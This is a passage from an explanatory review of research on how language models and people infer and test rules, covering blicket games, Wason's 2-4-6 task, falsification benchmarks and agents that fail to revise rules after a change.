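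More reasoning did not help these models. Longer answers were associated with slightly lower accuracy, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini ruled out hypotheses more slowly in "all" games when set to reason harder. The amount of information a model gained from its tests did predict success, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in an earlier version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper.

### Do exploration and scaffolding remove the preference?

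In 2026, Samiei and colleagues published a four-object experiment that included newer models and adults who ran their own tests. The table shows how often each learner got both the objects and the rule right.

| Learner | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
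| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 had almost closed the gap and did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues also say that even strong models generally score below the top human performers on the "all" rule, but they defined top performers as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

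People did better when they chose the tests themselves. Samiei and colleagues paired each explorer with a second person who watched the same tests and results. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. The benefit seems to come from seeing the results of one's own tests.

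The explorers still did worse on "all" rules than on "any" rules. But only about half of the 17 who failed under the "all" rule had mistaken it for an "any" rule. The rest recognised that the blickets had to act together but picked the wrong ones. A gap in accuracy between the two rules therefore does not directly measure the preference.

Software around a model can help too. GX-Chen and colleagues had models write many hypotheses as short programs, discarded those that contradicted the record, and asked for a next step that would disprove some of the rest. With enough hypotheses at the start, the models did as well on "all" rules as on "any" rules. Jhaveri and colleagues tried a simpler method, prompting the model to construct a test opposite to the previous one in some respect. In blicket games with "any", "all" and a third kind of rule, the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57%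 to 86% when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered it from 64% to 56% when it didn't. These figures combine the three kinds of rule, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model had a weaker preference for "any".

Some models no longer need such help on simple machines. Without scaffolding, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved every ordinary "any" and "all" game that Alderete and colleagues gave it. However, they named both rules in their instructions, while GX-Chen and colleagues mentioned only "some hidden rule" in their basic instructions. The perfect score may be due to a better model, the hint, or both. Either way, the preference for single causes that was common in early 2025 is not a fixed property of language models.

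### Does the preference come from human text?

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models absorbed the preference from text written by adults, though they call this speculation. The models' resemblance to adults fits this explanation, but models don't reason about causes exactly as people do. Dettki, Wu and Rehder, in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with people on 11 causal-judgement tasks. They found that most models followed more rule-like strategies than people, who seemed to allow for unmentioned causes.

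The blicket test also doesn't separate familiarity from simplicity. "F is enough" involves one object and "D and F are both needed" involves two, so a learner that prefers short explanations will give the same answer as one that has mostly read about single causes. Describing the machine as something people expect to have joint causes, such as a safe that takes two keys, could separate them. If the preference then disappeared or reversed, familiarity would be the better explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues tried a wording meant to suggest joint causes, in which the objects have "blicketness" inside them, and the bias persisted. But "blicketness" is an invented word, so this wording didn't give the model a familiar setting. Familiarity is easier to recognise when models mistake unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris or Frogger.

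### Too simple or too complicated?

The networks that ignored every complex feature and the models that left out a blicket all chose rules that were too simple. But models also propose rules that are too complicated, as they often do in the card game Eleusis.

Something similar happened when Alderete and colleagues changed the machine's rule partway through a game. In the hardest version, the new rule required C, D and E together. Without scaffolding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 8 of the 30 games where it could have seen evidence of the change, and in all eight it named all five objects as blickets. When its prompt included a plan with separate steps for testing single objects, testing combinations, reflecting and verifying, it failed in 2 of 33. It probably named the extra objects because it had not managed to rule them out, not because it preferred a longer rule.

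It is unclear whether the five-object answer is the more complicated one. It is longer than "C, D and E" when written as a list of necessary objects, but arguably shorter when written as "everything has to be on the machine". As with "green" and "grue", which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe the rules.

A single account of both kinds of error would have to predict which one will occur. Mingard and colleagues' experiments show how it could do so. The function that a network learned most often was typically simpler than the true one when the network had a strong preference for simplicity, and typically more complex when the preference was weaker. The direction of the error depended on how strong this preference was relative to the number of possible functions, which grows with complexity.

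To apply this to a language model, researchers would need a measure of complexity that matches how the model represents rules, and a separate estimate of how strongly it prefers simple ones. Otherwise they could explain any error afterwards by calling the preference too strong or too weak. They would also have to account for poor testing by the model, since a learner that never tries removing an unnecessary condition will keep it in its rule. Errors might instead come from familiarity, with models favouring common rules whether these are shorter or longer than the correct one. The blicket studies don't measure these factors separately.

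### Why a learner needs a preference

A strong prior can also help a learner. Kosoy and colleagues give the example of someone trying to turn on the lights in a new apartment. If they assume that wall switches control lights, they need to try only a few switches, whereas without that assumption they might knock on the wall, shuffle on the carpet or rotate the lamp. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues likewise connect people's skill at inferring causes from a few observations with their prior knowledge of which causal relations to expect.

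On this view, the learner errs because its prior doesn't match its environment. Suppose a learner always concludes from the evidence about D and F, with 90% confidence, that F is enough. If nine machines in ten work that way, it is right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated, while a learner that picks either explanation at random is right half the time. In an experiment where half the machines need both objects, the first learner's accuracy falls to 50%, so it is badly overconfident even though it reasons exactly as before. Lucas and colleagues similarly say that their adult participants have the advantage in common situations, while children's flexibility helps in new ones.

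This is a good reply. Researchers tend to choose unusual rules because familiar ones would be too easy, so error rates in their experiments probably overstate how often the same preferences mislead a model in ordinary use. That is less reassuring for an agent in unfamiliar software, which may be unable to tell at first whether its usual expectations apply.

A strong prior also does little damage if the learner keeps testing. At odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "F is enough", a single trial of F alone would show whether that rule was true on a reliable machine. Even if each result were only twice as likely under the other rule, seven such results would outweigh the prior, since 2⁷ is 128. This argument does not apply to GPT-4o's failures with the complete record, which only one hypothesis fitted.

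Removing the prior would not help either. GX-Chen and colleagues say their method of listing hypotheses flattens the model's prior, and the method worked well. But their prompt allowed only "any" and "all" rules, which is itself a strong prior. Eight objects can go on the machine in 256 combinations, counting the empty machine. Without the limit to "any" and "all" rules, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible machines, and a learner with no preference among them could infer nothing from tests about untried combinations.

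## How learners test the rule they already hold

A learner that starts with a false hypothesis can still find the rule if it runs a test that the hypothesis fails. A *positive test* is a trial the learner expects to satisfy its hypothesis, and a *negative test* is a trial it expects to violate the hypothesis. For a player who believes "add two each time", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative one. People mostly run positive tests. Psychologists have often called this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Several groups have recently looked for it in language models.

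### How Wason's students tested

Of Wason's 29 students, 22 first announced a wrong rule, six first announced the right one, and one never announced a rule. Fifteen of the 22 found the right rule on a later attempt, so 21 students eventually found it.

The six wrote an average of 8 triples before they announced a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22. They also wrote more triples that conflicted with their own ideas. Wason compared each reason a student gave with the triple beside it and with every later triple, and counted how many fitted the reason and how many didn't. The average ratio of triples that didn't fit to triples that did was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. The losing player described earlier was typical of the 22. Her triple 1-3-5 conflicted with the "even numbers" she had written beside two earlier triples, and everything else fitted, so her ratio was 2 to 8, or 0.25.

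This ratio is not quite a count of negative tests. All nine of the winning player's triples fit the reasons she wrote beside them, including 6-4-2, which she described as even numbers decreasing in twos. Her triples conflicted with her earlier reasons because she kept trying new ideas. We can't tell whether she expected a yes or a no to 6-4-2.

Wason considered whether the participants who announced wrong rules just wanted to get the experiment over with. He thought this unlikely, since they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. Another possible explanation was that they were used to number puzzles with only one right answer. A few may have announced a rule as a quick way to check it, since the experimenter told them whether it was right. Wason replied that in real life nobody is there to tell people whether their rule is right.

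### What each kind of test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that running positive tests is not the same as avoiding refutation. Let H be the set of triples that fit the hypothesis and R the set of triples that fit the true rule. A positive test tries a triple inside H and refutes the hypothesis if the answer is no, while a negative test tries a triple outside H and refutes it if the answer is yes. Which of these refutations is possible depends on how H and R are related.

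The table keeps the hypothesis "add two each time" and changes the rule.

| Relation | Example of the rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is narrower than R | any increasing triple | 6-8-10: yes, as every positive test will be | 2-4-7: yes, refuted |
| H is broader than R | consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5: no, refuted | 2-4-7: no, as every negative test will be |
| H and R overlap | three even numbers | 1-3-5: no, refuted | 4-6-2: yes, refuted |
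| H and R share nothing | any decreasing triple | 6-8-10: no, refuted | 9-5-1: yes, refuted |
| H equals R | add two each time | 6-8-10: yes | 2-4-7: no |

The opening triple satisfies the rule, so the fourth case can arise in the 2-4-6 game only if the player ignores that triple. In the fifth case the hypothesis is true, so no test can refute it.

Wason's game is an example of the first case. A player could try a thousand triples that rise by two and get a yes every time. In the second case, a player who ran only negative tests would see every prediction come true and could become just as confident in a false rule.

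A negative test doesn't always refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. In Wason's game, 6-4-2 is a negative test of "add two", but the answer is no, as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose again that the numbers run from 1 to 30. Only about 15% of possible triples are increasing, so a negative test chosen at random has roughly a 15% chance of refuting "add two", and ten such tests together have an 80% chance. An increasing triple with uneven gaps would refute it immediately, but a player has little reason to pick one unless she already suspects that only the order matters.

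Klayman and Ha then asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a hypothesis when the learner doesn't know how H and R are related. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a doctor's rule for spotting it also picks out 100 patients, 60 of whom have it. The rule wrongly includes 40 patients and misses 40 others. If the doctor examines a patient her rule picks out, she has a 40% chance of finding a mistake. If she examines one of the other 900, the chance is about 4%, because the 40 missed patients are spread among many more people. In general, if H and R each cover a share *p* of all cases, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute a false hypothesis as a negative one, which is nine times in this example.

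Klayman and Ha argue that this situation is common, because people usually want to explain something fairly rare and won't take a hypothesis seriously if it predicts far too many or too few cases. Even "any increasing triple" covers only about a sixth of all triples. Wason's game causes trouble because "add two" is far narrower than the true rule.

Positive testing is sensible when the rule covers a minority of cases and the hypothesis is about as broad as the rule, or somewhat broader. It can't expose the error when every case that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule. A learner that can't tell which situation it is in should run both positive and negative tests. The choice of test also depends on which mistake would be worse. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants she expects to be good, while a doctor who fears missing an infectious disease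 should examine people she expects to be healthy.

One change to Wason's game made players much more successful, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. In an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenter called increasing triples DAX and all others MED, instead of answering yes or no. The players treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. Testing their ideas about MED led them to the useful triples, because any triple they expected to be MED lay outside their hypothesis about DAX.

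### Language models play the number game

Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *WILT*, gave language models an early version of the game with 50 hidden rules. A model could test up to 30 triples and then had one guess. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules. Many models kept testing triples that fitted their current hypothesis, and some repeated earlier tests. DeepSeek-v2.5-chat used about 27 tests per game, and nearly 10 of them were exact repeats, which could not reveal anything new because the rules never changed.

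Jhaveri and colleagues built a larger version to measure confirmation bias directly. Each of their 80 test episodes opens with a triple that fits four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 79-43-31 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a triple for 45 rounds, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right. An episode counts as a success if any guess was correct, even if the model later dropped it, so the score measures whether a model ever thinks of the rule, not whether it settles on that rule. A second model turns each guess into a short program that checks whether the next triple fits the guess.

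The study covered eight models. Three of them, all Qwen3 models, played both with and without reasoning before they answered, which made eleven settings in total. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in mid-2025. In every setting, models ran more compatible than incompatible tests. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14, or about one incompatible test in eight, to 0.72.

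Across models and prompts, a higher ratio went with more success. The three Qwen3 models show that this is not the whole explanation:

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning made all three models more successful, even though they ran a smaller share of incompatible tests. It may have helped them think of better hypotheses or draw better conclusions from the answers.

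Some models gained nothing from testing. GPT-4o found the rule in nine of 80 episodes, each time on its first guess, before it had tested anything. In the other 71, it never found the rule, despite 45 tests.

### Prompts and training that encourage falsification

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on methods that psychologists had used with people. One was *think in opposites*, which they also used in the blicket games. Here they used it to ask the model for a triple that is opposite to the example in one respect. The other was *dual goal*, the DAX and MED version of the game, in which the model has to state both rules.

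They report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those averages match only the six settings with reasoning. Averaging their results over all eleven settings gives an increase from 32% to 39%. The table shows each prompt separately.

| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five settings without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
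| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The dual-goal condition made models without reasoning perform worse. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%, and all its remaining successes were first guesses. Stating two rules at every turn may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately.

Even with reasoning, the effect of dual goal depended on the kind of rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 15 on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 13 to 8 out of 15 on rules about odd and even numbers. These are small samples. The improvement may have occurred because having to describe the triples that break "all positive" naturally leads a model to try a negative number.

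A prompt helps only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way by default. They recorded a model's tests and reasoning under the think-in-opposites prompt, then trained a model to produce the same tests under the ordinary prompt. The training data contained 72,000 tests. The evaluation rules differed from the training rules, but some were closely related to them, such as "at least one even" and "at least one odd".

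Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own prompted tests, about the same as with the prompt alone. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% in the same way, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Learning from the larger model raised the smaller model's score to 59% with tests chosen under the special prompt and 44% with tests chosen under the ordinary one. More than half of the 38-point improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, even though nearly all of that model's ordinary tests were compatible with its guesses.

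Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. In the blicket games, training raised Qwen3-32B's success by 20 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the prompt. None of the trained 8B models improved significantly in those games.

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models competition mathematics problems and up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. On problems from AIME 2025, an American competition, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33% before training and 60% after it. The 32B model's gains were too small to be significant. Because the model was told each time that its answer was wrong, the experiment shows that it had become more likely to try a different approach, but not that it had become better at discovering its own mistakes. Jhaveri and colleagues did not compare these models with one trained on ordinary tests, so training on any long series of attempts might have had a similar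 effect.

### A game of categories

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with things. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and has to find the experimenters' category, here "animal". The items all come from a narrower category, here "vertebrate", so that the player's first hypothesis will usually be too narrow. The player has 20 turns. On each turn it either tests three new items or guesses the category, and it learns at once whether a guess is right. The 100 games come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a tree of categories.

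A successful game by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat shows how a negative test can help. The opening items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye, and the model's hypothesis was that every item had to be a sense organ. It then tested heart, kidney and lung, which are not sense organs, and they conformed too. On the next turn it correctly guessed "anatomical body parts".

Twelve models played, with success rates from 12% for GPT-5-Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 27% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for models not trained to reason at length.

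Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to the 1,200 individual games, accounting for general differences between models and for errors in the answers they received. The odds of winning a game with only negative tests were about 63 times the odds with only positive tests. For a typical model receiving correct answers, the estimates imply an 88% chance of winning with only negative tests and a 10% chance with only positive tests.

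At every test, GPT-5-Mini then judged whether the player's hypothesis was narrower than the rule, broader, overlapping, separate or equal, which applies Klayman and Ha's analysis turn by turn. For nearly all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow more than half the time, as the design intended. The share of tests that refuted the player's hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. This share was much lower for models that ran more positive tests (a correlation of −0.94), largely as expected, since a positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. But GPT-5.2-Chat won more games than GPT-OSS-20B, even though only about half of its tests refuted its hypothesis.

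### Does negative testing cause the success?

A correlation across models is weak evidence of cause, because a more capable model may both choose better tests and reason better about the answers. Comparing games played by the same model avoids this problem. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 20% of the time in the games it won and 50% of the time in those it lost. But the games differed in difficulty. "Artifact" was by far the hardest category, and models also ran the most positive tests when it was the answer. The regression didn't account for category, so some of the apparent effect of positive testing may be due to the difficulty of the category.

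Failure can also lower the measured ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues counted tests up to the first correct guess in successful episodes, but all 45 tests in unsuccessful ones. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning and the ordinary prompt, about 86% of the counted tests came from failed episodes. If a stuck model keeps running the same kind of positive test, the extra tests counted in its failed episodes lower its ratio.

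The prompts provide better evidence because the same models played the same episodes with and without them. The prompts clearly helped the models that reasoned. But the "think in opposites" prompt also includes advice on interpreting the answers, which is that a feature is probably irrelevant if its opposite still fits the rule. With this prompt, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. So the prompt may have worked partly by improving the model's conclusions.

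Errors by the models that judged the answers are a smaller concern in the number game than in the category game. A member of Jhaveri and colleagues' team checked 200 verdicts on guesses by hand and found 198 correct. The judge also rejected all of the roughly 3,200 guesses in the 71 failed episodes. If it often accepted false guesses, it would have marked some of GPT-4o's later guesses as correct. Hugging Face's simulations in the card game Eleusis reduce the need for such verdicts, although a language model still has to translate the guess into code.

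In the category game, each model answered its own questions in a separate conversation, so weaker models often received less accurate feedback. Most models answered correctly 85% to 95% of the time. In a regression, Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of these errors on success, but they had checked only one test and one guess per game. If 90% of answers are right, a game with ten answers has a 65% chance of containing an error, but checking two of those answers would find an error only 19% of the time. The regression could easily have missed a real effect.

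The same models also labelled the tests as positive or negative, and the human check did not cover these labels. In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat tried chair, car and computer when its hypothesis was that the words contain the letter "o". This was labelled a negative test, but on the next turn the player wrote that all three words contain an "o", so it had apparently expected them to fit.

A more basic objection is that these games favour negative tests. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the opening items to make the first hypothesis too narrow, and they say that negative testing isn't always better. Jhaveri and colleagues' rules are more mixed. For example, if the hidden rule is "all cube numbers" and the model guesses "at least one odd", a positive test such as 3-4-5 refutes the guess. Neither study therefore shows that models test badly in general. Showing that would also require games in which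 the first hypothesis is usually too broad, to see whether models change their tests to suit.

The scores are also out of date, because the newest model in the number game was from 2025 and stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5.2-Chat. Even GPT-5.2-Chat ran mostly negative tests, so a preference for positive tests is not a general feature of language models.

### When the learner lacks the right idea

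GPT-5.2-Chat lost a game where the answer was "artifact", although it labelled nine of its 14 tests as negative. The opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. Its second test showed that the items didn't all have to contain a coil, and its third, with gear, spring and pulley, showed that they didn't have to be electrical components. It later learned that rock, tree and river did not conform, while chair, car and computer did. "Man-made things" fits all of these results, but the model guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", then the letter "o", then "non-living things" and then "countable nouns", and ran out of turns.

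In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, syllables or some other feature of the words themselves. Its hypotheses in won games were more often too narrow, while those in lost games more often covered some of the true category and some things outside it. Refuting such a hypothesis helps only if the model then thinks of a better one.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate thinking of a rule from testing it. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests and five guesses. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-32B found the rule 77% of the time. This task was much easier than the full game, since five different guesses would succeed 42% of the time without any testing. But the model's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests also rose to 1.00, from 0.14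 in the full game, though nobody had told it to look for counterexamples. Some of that difference may be due to the shorter game, which left no time for the model to get stuck.

Adding the think-in-opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio again for the two larger models, but hardly changed how often they found the rule. Qwen3-14B's ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.91, and it found the rule 79% of the time in both cases. Like Tweney's players with their two rules, the models seem to have chosen more useful tests once they had other possibilities in mind, and more negative testing after that added little.

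## When evidence should make a learner give up a rule

A good test helps only if the learner acts on the result. *Revision* means changing a hypothesis, or one's confidence in it, because of new evidence. *Premature commitment* means settling on a hypothesis while a feasible test could still change the decision. The losing player in Wason's game committed prematurely when she announced "add two", since one more triple with uneven gaps would have refuted it.

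Every answer in that game was true, so one contradiction was enough to refute a rule. In other settings, a bad result may be a fluke, and giving up a rule after one failure would mean discarding many true rules. A learner therefore has to judge how many failures are enough to reject a rule.

### A key that stops working

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle in which one can calculate the answer. An agent has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. With most chests, the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. With a share ν of chests, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed try produces the message "nothing" in either case. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

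π(*k*) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^*k*)

where 0.2 is the chance that a good key fails. A failure is certain if the lock has changed and has a 20% chance if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five. If 5% of locks have changed, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 19, then 25 to 19, then 125 to 19.

| Failures so far | Chance the lock has changed | Chance the key works next | Chance the hammer works next |
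|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

If the agent has one try left, the hammer is the better choice when π > 0.8(1 − π), or when π is above about 44%. The agent should therefore use the key again after one failure and switch after two. Trying the key a second time on a changed lock is a justified mistake, but trying it a third time is stubborn.

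That conclusion depends on the prior. If only one lock in a thousand had changed, the chance of a change would be just 11% after three failures and 38% after four, so the agent should keep using the key until the fifth failure. An observer who sees an agent try the key a fourth time therefore can't tell whether it is being sensible or stubborn without knowing how often locks change and how often good keys fail.

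Sticking with the key is harder to justify when the learner has tries to spare. With two tries left after one failure, using each tool once, in either order, opens the chest 84% of the time, compared with 76% for using the key twice. The hammer is also a better test of whether the lock has changed, because a failure with the hammer rules out a change, while another failure with the key only makes one more likely.

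### From hedging to decisions

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used this puzzle to study how training affects how readily a model switches. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a program that used the formula. After each failure the program switched with probability π(*k*), so after two failures it picked up the hammer in 57% of games. This is *hedging*, because a player maximizing its chance of winning would switch every time.

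The models learned to hedge in almost the same proportions. Imitating the program was enough to do this, so it doesn't show that they calculated a belief. The researchers then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the actions that led to reward. Here the models earned a reward by getting past the obstacle within a limited number of moves. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer over the key.

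| Situation | Chance of a change | Before reinforcement learning | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | key |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | hammer |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | hammer |

This training moved the models towards the better choice in both directions. It could have made them more stubborn instead, because the key usually works and so earns most of the rewards. The training also made their choices a worse guide to the probabilities, because the reward depends on winning, not on matching bets to the evidence.

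The result was different when the training games seldom showed a timely switch, because most came from a player that waited for four failures before trying the hammer. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures, nine out of ten models learned it if reinforcement learning used small groups of attempts. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, no model learned it in 90 training runs. Those models hardly ever tried the hammer in time to be rewarded for it, while the key kept earning rewards. Training cut the already small probability they gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

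### Counting successful groups

Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds that a run would learn to switch from a number they calculated before training.

Their reinforcement learning method has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and strengthens the actions in attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the group. To learn the switch, the model needs a group in which at least one attempt uses the hammer in time and wins. If *q* is the chance that a single attempt does so, a group of *N* attempts contains such a win with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Summing this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of groups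 with such a win.

Suppose *q* is 1% for changed locks and zero for the rest, and 5% of locks have changed. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of four has 25,600 groups, about 1,280 with a changed lock. Each of these has a 3.9% chance of containing a win, which gives about 50 successful groups. With groups of 256, the same number of attempts makes only 400 groups, about 20 with a changed lock, of which about 18 succeed. Both runs should produce about 51 winning attempts, but in the second run most of these fall in groups that already have one.

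In the experiments, a run had an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 35, a one in ten chance when it was 10, and a nine in ten chance when it was 80. The switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions was therefore learnable. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the number predicted.

The figure of 35 applies only to this puzzle and way of training. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and every model used only a toy language of 108 words and symbols. The fitted formula also failed to predict results for model sizes and low learning rates outside the range used to fit it. Large language models are trained on many descriptions of people trying another tool, so a timely switch may not be rare for those models.

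Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text. The model was told that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, it switched tools about 74% of the time when its prior strongly favoured the usual tool, and 95% of the time when its prior favoured that tool weakly. A single failure justifies a switch only if at least 14% of locks have changed, so this model would give up too soon in the version of the puzzle where 5% have changed. The model often replied with invalid actions, so the researchers could not train it on the game. How the count applies to large models remains unknown.

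### Rules that change without notice

Larger models face a similar problem in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). In one of its 256 episodes, the agent plays a production supervisor who decides how strongly to intervene in a work order. The four possible actions range from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. Each case lists eight facts, such as the hours of labour remaining. Three of them determine the best action, and the agent must find out which three and in what direction each one shifts the choice. Before each of 12 batches of cases, the agent may invent up to 16 cases and see how well every action would have done.

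About halfway through, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant facts is replaced by another, and a second starts to have the opposite effect. The table shows each model's score and how often it gave the same description of the relevant facts and their directions before the change and at the end.

| Model | Score | Same description before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 12% |
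| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 54% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 33% |

The paper's "calibrated accuracy" score measures how good the chosen actions were, on a scale where random choices average 0 and always choosing the best action gives 100. The score does not take into account how confident the agent was.

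In 36.3% of the episodes where an agent completed both descriptions, the two were identical. This does not always mean the agent held on to a learned rule, since Llama-3.1-8B scored little better than chance even before the change and had hardly learned one. GPT-6-Luna is a clearer case. It rarely rechecked its earlier results, repeating on average fewer than one earlier experiment per episode after the change, while Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about ten. Each of the stronger models also tended to identify more of the change in episodes where it repeated more experiments.

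The six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Wang, Lai and colleagues also ran seven of the models under altered conditions. Removing the change raised the average score by 5.3 points, and keeping the results of finished cases visible raised it by 10.3. (The paper's main text gives 6.2 and 9.4, excluding Qwen3.5-9B.) Forcing the agents to experiment before every batch increased the average number of experiments per episode from about 43 to 63 but didn't improve the scores.

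The paper concludes that agents learn well from evidence they receive but are poor at gathering it. The 10.3-point gain is weaker support for this than it seems, because in the ordinary condition the software deletes each finished case from the agent's context and keeps only the scores. Part of the gain may therefore come from preserving results the agent had already seen. Old results can also mislead an agent. Qwen3.8-27B did 3.9 points worse when they stayed in view, and almost stopped repeating earlier experiments.

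### Settling early in a search

A learner can also commit too early when the task stays the same. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three search tasks with a fixed number of queries. In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by querying its height at points it chooses. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, some branches that start badly end up better than the ones that start well. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false switches and learns how many hidden conditions the setting satisfies. Most of the score depends on one combination of four switches, and getting only some of the four right earns none of that part.

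In each task, an early success falsely suggests that the best answer lies nearby. In one HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries widely and placed the other 42 around the low hills.

The next table compares GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, with a simple program for each task. In HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. Results are percentages of the highest possible score.

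| Task | GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 | Simple program, 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 72 | 75 | 97 |
| TreeSearch | 63 | 94 | 96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 78 | 76 | 84 |

An ideal searcher would gain nothing from splitting its queries among separate runs, because it could make the same queries in one run and use what it learned along the way. GPT-5 gained a lot from splitting them in TreeSearch, which shows that it used its long run badly. When it starts a new run, it has no early success to stick to, and four runs also give it four chances at a lucky start.

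More reasoning did not solve the problem, and GPT-5-mini's score in HillSearch was lower with medium reasoning (58) than with minimal reasoning (77). More queries helped the models much less than they helped the programs. But JafariRaviz and colleagues designed both the landscapes and the programs, which may have favored the programs, and they tested only models from 2025 or earlier. These tasks also measure how models commit to a place in a search, and the results may not apply exactly to how they commit to a rule.

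### Three causes that look alike

An agent may keep using a false rule because it never looked for evidence against it, because it saw the evidence but disregarded it or explained it away, or because it has forgotten the evidence. Forgetting can happen when the harness, the software that runs the agent, drops earlier turns of a long game. All three look like stubbornness from outside, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing what evidence the agent can see.

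| Cause | What to change | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| never sought the evidence | supply the results of good tests | the agent drops the rule |
| forgot the evidence | restore the agent's own earlier results | the agent drops the rule |
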